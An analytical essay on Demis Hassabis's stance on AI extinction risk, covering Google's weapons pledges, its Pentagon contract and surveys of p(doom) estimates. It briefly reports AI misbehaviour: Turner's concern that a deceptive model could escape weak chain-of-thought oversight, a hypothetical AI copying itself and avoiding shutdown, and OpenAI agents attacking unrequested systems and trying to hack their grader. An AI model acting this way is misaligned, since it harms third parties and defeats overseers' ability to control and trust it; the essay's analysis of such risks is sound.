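There is good evidence that he did. In 2012, when DeepMind was a small company with nothing to sell, he privately told Musk to add AI to his list of threats to civilisation. He already had some reason to make AI sound powerful, because start-ups need investors and Musk later became one of DeepMind's. But someone raising money would more naturally have emphasised the benefits.

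The terms he sought from Google in 2014 are stronger evidence, since a seller who asks a buyer for restrictions may have to accept a lower price or lose the deal. He wanted an independent ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology, and its creation was reportedly a condition of the sale. He also obtained a promise that nobody would use the technology for what he called "military or intelligence purposes" (quoted in Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). He signed the letter on robust and beneficial AI in January 2015, eight years before the critics accused AI companies of advertising through fear. His signature adds less evidence, because the letter was mostly about AI's benefits and signing it carried little risk.

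Together, these episodes make it unlikely that he invented his concern to sell Gemini, but none of them shows how probable he thought a disaster was.

### What became of the ethics board

The board achieved very little. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says it met once, informally, in 2015, and that the company then effectively abandoned it. Hassabis later tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, but Pichai refused.

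*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Hassabis tells Mallaby what he learned from these negotiations. He had wanted a "trustless" guarantee of safety, one that would work even if Google's managers did not deserve trust. He came to think this was unrealistic. A governance board, he said, "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He thought a written charter was no better, because "it's not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance" and people would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He decided to earn the trust of Google's leaders and take part in the discussion when a safety question came up. He called this moving from idealist to realist, "but hopefully still with your values".

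Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, thinks Hassabis drew the wrong lesson. He argues that an executive who takes part in decisions is under the same pressure as a board, with less scrutiny. An executive also owns shares in the company, likes his colleagues and identifies with the firm. Turner adds that Hassabis embraced trust only after Pichai had turned down the alternative. Hassabis may still be right about boards, but he may have persuaded himself of that after losing the negotiation, as people often do.

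Hassabis's comments to Mallaby suggest he thinks nobody can sensibly set clear limits years ahead. If so, he may have signed later documents to express his values, without intending them to restrict him when circumstances changed.

### The 2018 pledge and its removal from Google's rules

One document Hassabis signed, the Future of Life Institute's 2018 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, was an explicit promise. Its signatories called for laws against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Since no such laws existed yet, they promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. DeepMind itself signed, as did all its founders and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers. The pledge now has 5,218 signatories.

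Google made a related promise in the same year, in response to objections from thousands of its employees to Project Maven, a defence contract. It published a set of AI Principles that listed, under "Applications we will not pursue", weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. It then dropped its bid for a $10 billion military contract.

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-authored the post in which Google removed both exclusions. Days later he defended the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying that "our values and our intent has not changed" but that the world had. He argued that many companies now offered capable models, some Chinese and some free to download, so Google could no longer keep the technology from armies by withholding its own. He also thought that Western democratic values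 were under threat and that Google had a duty to help where it was especially capable, such as defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but said some countries were building them and "that's just a reality".

That April, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he replied, adding, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental principle had always been to go ahead only where the benefits substantially outweighed the harms, and that Google would also continue to respect international law and human rights.

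Turner replies that Hassabis can't both remove the prohibitions and say that nothing has changed. He also denies that weighing benefits against harms is a principle, because a principle is meant to stop you talking yourself out of it when the benefits look large. Hassabis has a partial defence, since a person with the same values can reach a different decision when the facts change, and the spread of capable models was a real change. But Google's 2025 text dropped the 2018 list of things the company would not do, so employees who had relied on that list lost a definite commitment, whether or not Hassabis's values had changed.

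He took much the same position in 2026. According to a Business Insider report that TechSpot summarised, he told a staff meeting in January that he was comfortable with Google's national security work and that it made sense to support democratically elected governments in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

### The Pentagon contract

Google's agreement with the Pentagon was much broader than that. It began in July 2025 with a contract worth up to $200 million, one of four that the Pentagon signed with AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

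In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its suppliers accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to keep Google from accepting such terms. He drafted a 25-page proposal for Google to require human control over each use of force and to have a review body of seven senior staff check its military contracts. On 1 April he sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him on to junior colleagues and, by Turner's account, never gave him an assessment.

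Google signed its deal with the Pentagon on 27 April, and a Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The reported terms let the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

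IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* described the clause on weapons and surveillance as a prohibition, but Turner considers it non-binding, and Kirsch called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Outsiders can't tell who is right because neither party to the contract has published it. Google defended the deal by saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

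Nearly 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified work. Turner left on 9 June and published his account in July. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the contract also prompted a group of London staff to seek union recognition, in a campaign that had begun with the February 2025 change. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) explained that she objected to what Google's technology might already do in war, not to a future catastrophe. Her case gives some support to the critics who feared in 2023 that talk of extinction would distract people from nearer harms.

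Turner sees a connection between the two. Researchers try to catch a deceptive model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He expects the Pentagon to run Gemini on isolated computers where Google's staff can't do this and where, by default, nobody else has the training. A model that was trying to escape human control would then have weak oversight and access to powerful people and infrastructure. Turner is partly guessing about how the Pentagon will set up the system, and he acknowledges that the military could train its own overseers. But if he is right, the contract increases the danger that Hassabis called a global priority in 2023.

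### Whether Hassabis kept his promise

On a narrow reading, Hassabis kept his promise not to support lethal autonomous weapons. These are only one kind of military technology, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used Gemini in one. Pichai ran the company that signed the contract, and Hassabis may have argued against it in private. Google also turns down some weapons work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, though its stated reason was a lack of resources.

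Turner reads the pledge more broadly. Hassabis kept building the best model he could for Google, which had given up its power to forbid the model's use in autonomous weapons and was supplying it to a military that wants them. Turner counts this as support. He argues that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility," so he doesn't think it helps that Google may never find out what the Pentagon does with the model.

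The wording of the pledge favours Turner. Its signatories made their promise because no law banned these weapons. A contract that permits any lawful purpose therefore leaves open the use they promised not to support, apart from a clause that Google may be unable to enforce. Whether that breaks the promise depends on what counts as "support", and reasonable people could disagree. But the pledge did not lead Hassabis to resign or to oppose the deal in public.

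Turner thinks a signatory in this position should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, renounce it, or quit. Hassabis does not appear to have done any of these. He made his remark that nothing had changed a year before the contract, so it was not a defence of the deal. Dean left Google in August 2026 to found a start-up. In a later version of *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner credits him with honouring the pledge, but admits that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon.

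### Believing a warning and being bound by it

The weapons case is strong evidence that a signature does little to constrain Hassabis or his company, but much weaker evidence about what he believes. He was still saying that lethal autonomous weapons should not exist in the same week that he defended dropping Google's rule against them. His reasons for dropping the rule were that other countries were building the weapons and that democracies needed help, and neither implies that he had come to think the weapons harmless. He may well have meant what he signed in 2018 and found, seven years later, that he wasn't willing to accept the consequences of acting on it.

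A commitment holds only if someone is able and willing to enforce it. Google's 2014 promise to DeepMind's founders on military use did not last, even though Perrigo describes it as part of a signed contract. By 2025 Hassabis, one of those founders, was a senior Google executive and co-wrote the post that ended the company's ban on weapons work. Turner concludes that the public should rely on binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, because people with strong ethical views "just don't do it reliably".

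The 2023 statement committed Hassabis to nothing, so he could not break it by building AGI as fast as his competitors. He could also believe the statement and still build it that fast, if he thought that others would build it less carefully without him. Given how early his concern began, his signature is reasonable evidence that he takes the risk of extinction seriously, but it is a poor guide to what he would do if caution meant falling behind.

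## How good are estimates of AI extinction risk?

Hassabis says nobody knows enough to put a figure on the danger, and his critics reply that he could give a rough one. Who is right depends partly on how useful such estimates are. Thousands of people have given one since 2022, in surveys, forecasting tournaments and interviews. Their answers vary enormously depending on who is answering, the definition of disaster and the period covered.

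### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 people who got this version of the question was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

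Other respondents got slightly different versions of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* stresses how similar the answers were. The median was 5% on every version except the one about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, where it was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

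Wording had a much larger effect on the same researchers' forecasts of human-level AI. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. A machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. If wording can shift their answers by almost seventy years, these researchers are unlikely to have a firm estimate of something as remote as extinction.

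Some researchers also object to who answered the survey. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI scientists, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias by traits such as age or place of work less likely, but people who find the subject silly may still have been less willing to take part.

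A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question before it began. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

### Experts and forecasters who did not converge

If people disagree because they have heard different arguments, debate should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions about politics and economics. They made forecasts alone, then in teams, and had incentives to be accurate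 and to write persuasive explanations.

After months of argument, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. It reported that the worried group finished with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might bring their estimates closer. The most useful one they found was independent testers concluding that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They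 expected even this to narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point.

The two groups disagreed much less when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted very low well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this result. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI was dangerous but that the danger was far off. Someone who heard only the 0.12% figure would have assumed that the sceptics found the whole idea absurd.

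### The 2026 panel

All those results predate the AI systems of the past two years. The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as one in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The panel also considered how the risk would change with the speed of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The table gives the median expert's answers.

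| Deadline | Slow progress | No scenario specified | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are more useful than a bare p(doom) because they come with an outcome, a date and a condition. A minister who thinks rapid progress is likely can use the right-hand column. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the columns differ partly because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Hassabis makes a similar point about needing time to do things properly, and the panel shows that people can attach numbers to that concern.

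The definition of a catastrophe matters at least as much as the speed. Experts surveyed by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%, according to a chart Axios published. The panel's figure for 2030 is 0.3%, about seventy times lower. But the two groups may not disagree, because the survey counted as catastrophic anything that killed a million people or cost more than $100 billion, while the panel's threshold is over 800 million deaths.

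The institute has since begun asking AI models too. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the combined forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. The individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. By then AI had caught up with superforecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that nobody yet knows how far this skill carries over to other kinds of questions. The models also learned from much the same text, including the earlier estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four people working independently.

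### What can be scored

Forecasters earn trust by being well calibrated, which means events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Nobody can check estimates of extinction risk this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to compare the estimates with the outcome.

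Humanity's survival is also weak evidence about which forecasts are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 30%. The first therefore gives survival a 99% chance and the second gives it 70%. If people are still here in 2036, someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should lean towards the first by only 59% to 41%.

Researchers have therefore looked for related events on which forecasts can be scored. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers ought to change people's minds about the long-term risk. The 2026 panel was asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Harford (2026), in *The problem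 with P(doom)*, sees asking about smaller disasters as an advantage of the institute's approach, because people can observe them and may learn something about larger ones. But skill at predicting smaller disasters might not carry over to extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned about forecasting records in general.

Forecasts of AI progress are the easiest to check, and they have done badly. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it a little. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI had reached 94% by September. In December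 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to include, but the pattern also appears outside his selection. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

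It is tempting to conclude that the same people must have underestimated the chance of extinction. The sceptics' low figures did depend partly on powerful AI being a long way off, and that part of their case is now weaker. The panel's results give an idea of how much difference it makes. If we treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, someone who thought rapid progress 20% likely should have put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at:

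0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If events persuade this person that rapid progress is 80% likely, the risk rises to 8.4%. This large increase comes entirely from the first step of the argument. The 10% for a world of rapid progress is a judgement about whether powerful AI would be uncontrollable or fall into the wrong hands, and whether anyone could stop it. A score on mathematics problems doesn't test that judgement. People who underestimated how fast AI would learn mathematics may also have underestimated how fast it would help with safety research. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth so far, so they may be better at predicting AI's effects on the world than its capabilities.

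### Figures from named people

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman, gave an estimate of extinction risk in 2011, in reply to written questions from the blogger Alexander Kruel. Legg said the answer depended on the deadline, since humans would probably die out eventually anyway. For extinction within a year or so of human-level AI, he suggested the chance might be 5% or 50%, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He gave this range while admitting as much ignorance as Hassabis does.

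The estimates that other people have given are for several different outcomes, and many have no deadline.

| Person | Date | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011 | 5% to 50% | Human extinction | About a year after human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | 10% to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | 10% to 20% | "Doom", not defined | None |
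| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Alex Turner | September 2026 | About one in three | AI takeover | None |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years |

Turner's two answers show how loosely even a careful speaker can use a number. His September figure should be higher than his October one, because a takeover need not kill everyone and one with no deadline has longer to happen. He may have become more worried in between, or he may believe that a takeover would come soon and kill nearly everyone. According to EconoTimes, NDTV Profit reported that he called the figure an intuitive judgement. If so, he may just have had "one in three" in mind as the chance of something very bad.

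Lists of such figures usually omit these details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives estimates ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, at 46%. Christiano gave that figure in 2023 for the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%. Amodei spoke of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But the Forecasting Research Institute, which is usually careful about definitions, wrote when introducing its forecasts by AI models that he had estimated a 25% chance of "human extinction".

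Hassabis is right that a figure from him would have no firmer basis than these and that nobody could check it. But most of the people in the table don't offer their figures as measurements, and the figures still show how worried each person is. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His estimate isn't a scientific result, but it makes his view much clearer than "non-zero" makes Hassabis's.

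### What happened to the numbers of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports all three statements.

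The warnings reached far more people than any before them. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the reach to timing, because voters had already turned against data centres, and warns that a claim can spread widely whether or not it is true. It would be hard to attribute the reach to the percentage, because Coxon's post, which drew most of the attention, did not contain one.

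Other experts did respond to the number itself. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. He and Hubinger roughly agree. Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon and said that "most people could die", but he gave no percentage, so it is much harder to tell whether he agrees with them. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the whole discussion as a "doom loop".

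Journalists soon changed the estimate. Hubinger had meant within ten years, or by about 2036, but The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the date to 2030, as did Shendruk. Both had probably confused Hubinger's "within the next decade" with Coxon's "by the end of the decade", which is six years earlier. Axios instead understated the risk by replacing more than one in ten with Hassabis's phrase, telling its readers that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity.

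In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complained, much as Shendruk had, that Hubinger was lending the authority of his job to a guess. Harford doubted that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures was a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI.

These reactions give Hassabis some reason for caution, but describing the risk in words did not work much better. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll, published eight days after the warnings, in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. "Moderate" had no figure attached and could mean almost anything.

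### Reasoning to an estimate from outside the field

One can also try to derive a figure from past events instead of asking people for their impressions. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked at groups of past events that might resemble the arrival of AGI and calculated the risk each would imply. Depending on how he chose and combined them, the chance of AGI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These estimates differ by more than a thousandfold, but most of the comparisons did not support the view that extinction is more likely than not, and few made the danger small enough to ignore.

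In his October 2026 essay, Timothy Gowers says he is no expert on the subject and that until recently he worried more about climate change. He describes the debate as a series of layers, starting with the objections that occur to everyone, then the standard replies, then the answers to those replies, and so on. He admits that until recently his own arguments came mostly from the first layer. When he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would have to want to kill us, and that it wasn't clear an AI could want anything. He now thinks that anyone who dismisses the risk for reasons like this should at least know that replies exist and have an answer to them. He later read the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives examples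 of each class.

This is a sensible way for an outsider to start, and it doesn't depend on trusting anyone's intuition. But it can mislead, because a sceptic who works through the replies to scepticism will tend to become more worried, just as someone who read Yudkowsky's book and then his critics would tend to become less worried.

Another mathematician, Klainerman (2026), draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he accepts that AI's recent results in mathematics are impressive but denies that they bring an intelligence explosion closer. He argues that today's systems get better at goals people set for them, and that nobody has explained how this would produce a new way of thinking, as Einstein did with general relativity. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of the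 parts of a cell but, after seventy years, still can't make those parts sustain one another.

Klainerman's argument applies mainly to machines that improve themselves without help. It gives little reassurance about the risk of someone using an AI no more original than today's to design a virus. It leads him to predict that humans will keep supplying the new ideas behind major advances in AI for the foreseeable future, and people can check that prediction. If he is wrong, one of the main reasons for a low estimate will be gone. Gowers would then have a better idea of which way to revise his own estimate, but he would still have no method for choosing between 3% and 30%.

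## What his forecasts, words and policy positions imply about his estimate

Hassabis gives no figure for the chance of a catastrophe, but he has put figures on when AGI will arrive and how much it will change the world, which are also uncertain. Anyone who takes his refusal at face value has to explain why he is so much more exact about those questions than about the danger. If he is hiding an estimate, readers have to infer it from his forecasts, his choice of words and the policies he supports.

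### When he expects AGI

*CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reported in May 2023 that Hassabis thought human-level AI might be close. He signed the statement on extinction the same month. In 2025, TIME reported his prediction that it was five to ten years away, which is cautious by the industry's standards.

Hassabis has given a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive capabilities will exist by the end of the decade. At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 20 January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked if he stood by that forecast, which he had made a year earlier. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the forum's transcript. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) lists the 50% among his statements that day, although he only agreed to it.

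Later in the same conversation he mentioned "my timelines of like five to 10 years away", which would mean 2031 to 2036. That doesn't quite fit with a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, which leaves at most a 50% chance that it arrives in the five years after that, so he evidently holds even his AGI forecast loosely.

During 2026 he moved his forecast for AGI earlier several times. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces the changes. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and at Stanford he said three to five years, give or take one. In May he told Axios that he still broadly expected it around 2030 but that 2029 was possible. By October he was telling the Wall Street Journal two to three years, adding, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calculates that this means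 roughly 2028 or 2029. She notes that other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecasts, so the exact path is in dispute, but his forecasts have clearly moved earlier.

In January he thought there was an even chance of AGI within about five years. Nine months later, in October, the middle of his range was two and a half years away, so he thought people had about half as much time to prepare.

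His shorter timeline ought to matter for his view of the risk, because his optimism depends on having enough time. At Davos he said he was "sure" that the best minds could solve the technical risk problem if they had the time and focus to work on it together, and on that condition he called it "a very tractable problem." If he now expects much less time, he should be more worried than he was in January, unless something else has reassured him, such as progress in safety research or the support other lab leaders gave in September to slower development. But his language in October was as balanced as before. He told the Journal, "It's not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana" (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*).

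His estimate of AGI's impact, "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed", is less precise. He has explained "10x the speed" as a century of change in a decade, which is fairly clear, but "10x of the Industrial Revolution" has no unit. Economists could measure the Industrial Revolution by income, life expectancy or the share of people who left farming, and ten times the change would mean something different in each case. Hassabis put "perhaps" before the phrase in his July essay, and he probably meant it as a vivid way of saying "enormous".

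### Why he dates AGI but gives no odds of disaster

Hassabis may give a date for AGI but no probability of extinction because people can check a date. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029, his October forecast will have been wrong, and in the meantime he can compare each new model with what he expected. He has also spent years watching unreleased models improve, which gives him good evidence for a forecast about AGI. He has no comparable evidence about extinction, and nobody could score his forecast of it afterwards.

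This accounts for the dates but not for "10x of the Industrial Revolution", which nobody could score either. The explanation also doesn't fit an answer he gave at Davos about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large, old galaxy. An audience member thought it was the strongest argument for doom, since other civilisations might have destroyed themselves with their technology. Hassabis disagreed, because we should then see the AIs that outlived them, or the huge structures those AIs had built. He guessed that humanity is already past the "Great Filter", a hypothetical step that almost no form of life gets through, and that this step was probably the evolution of multicellular life.

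His reply isn't conclusive, since we couldn't see an AI that killed its makers and then stayed on its home planet. Even if he is right, he has removed only one reason for a high estimate, and he said himself that it was no comfort about what happens next. Still, he was willing to guess about something that happened more than half a billion years ago and that nobody is likely to settle soon. He is evidently willing to make claims he can't check, though he gave no percentage for this one.

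Hassabis stresses a different reason, that the future depends on what people choose to do. But the arrival of AGI depends on their choices too. At Davos he said that companies and governments would have to coordinate if they wanted a slower pace, so he thinks a delay is possible. When he gives a date for AGI, he is presumably assuming that they won't arrange a delay, and he could estimate the risk on the same assumption.

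He seems to have done something similar at a summit in Dublin in October 2026. According to a report that Kanchwala cites, he warned that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. The report gives no probability, but a forecast with a deadline and a stated condition could easily include one.

Amodei's example is even harder to reconcile with this explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He writes that people can change the size of the risks and, with the right choices, make them very small. He says he came to this view before he founded Anthropic. Yet he has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, so he must think one can forecast people's choices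 too.

If Hassabis is "sure" that researchers would solve the technical problem given enough time, he must think the risk of losing control of AI would be close to zero if they had that time. In his view, then, nearly all of that risk comes from the race he described in July, and he has not estimated how large the risk from the race is.

A third possibility is that he gives no risk figure because it would do him or Google too much harm. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon does a technology company little harm, because investors and recruits take it as a sign that the work is going well. If Hassabis put the chance of extinction at 10%, interviewers would ask why Google was still building the technology. A figure of 0.1% would be safer in the short run, but critics would bring it up after the first serious accident.

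Amodei faces much the same problem but gives a figure, and this has not obviously hurt his company. He was already talking about a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe in 2023, and he told the Davos audience that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million that year to about $10 billion in 2025. Google also does not seem to stop all its staff from giving numbers, since Neel Nanda has put the risk of extinction at 10% or more while working at Google DeepMind.

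Still, Hassabis may have more to lose by speaking frankly about danger. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, runs it, and wants AI companies to compete on safety, so frankness suits the company's image. Hassabis ran one division of a listed company whose shareholders mostly bought into search and advertising. His words also carry more weight than those of one of his researchers. Ibrahim's answer, "not zero", is so close to his that it might reflect a company line, or only their years of working together.

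If the duties of a chief executive had kept him from giving a number, he should have been freer to give one after he changed jobs in August. Reports of the October interview contain an earlier date for AGI but no figure for the risk. This is only weak evidence that those duties were not the reason, because he is still an officer of Alphabet and the interviewer may not have asked.

Finally, he may have no stable estimate to give. His AGI forecast also shifts and he still gives it, but the time he expects to wait has changed only by a factor of about two since January. If his sense of the danger drifts from day to day between 0.1% and 30%, a factor of 300, he might reasonably feel that any single number would misrepresent him a week later. An unstable estimate would fit his shifts between "non-zero", "non-negligible" and "significant", and his hope in 2024 that he would have a better answer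 in five years.

An unstable estimate probably best explains why he gives no percentage, but it doesn't explain why he has never offered a range. Potential harm to him and Google is a more plausible reason for that omission, because if he said "somewhere between 1% and 30%", most headlines would contain only the 30%. He might also give a range if asked.

### What he has said about slowing down

Hassabis wants AI development to go more slowly if others will slow down too. When Minton Beddoes asked him at Davos about a popular backlash against AI, he said that "a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting might be good, "so that we can get this right societally", but that it would take some coordination. At the end of the session, she suggested that everyone should hope AGI took longer than the two men expected. He replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world."

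Amodei had already explained in that session why he thought they couldn't do it alone. He said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline, but that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He proposed to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said the race would then be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

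By September Amodei no longer wanted to wait for that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them. The swarm did little damage, but he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable one could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

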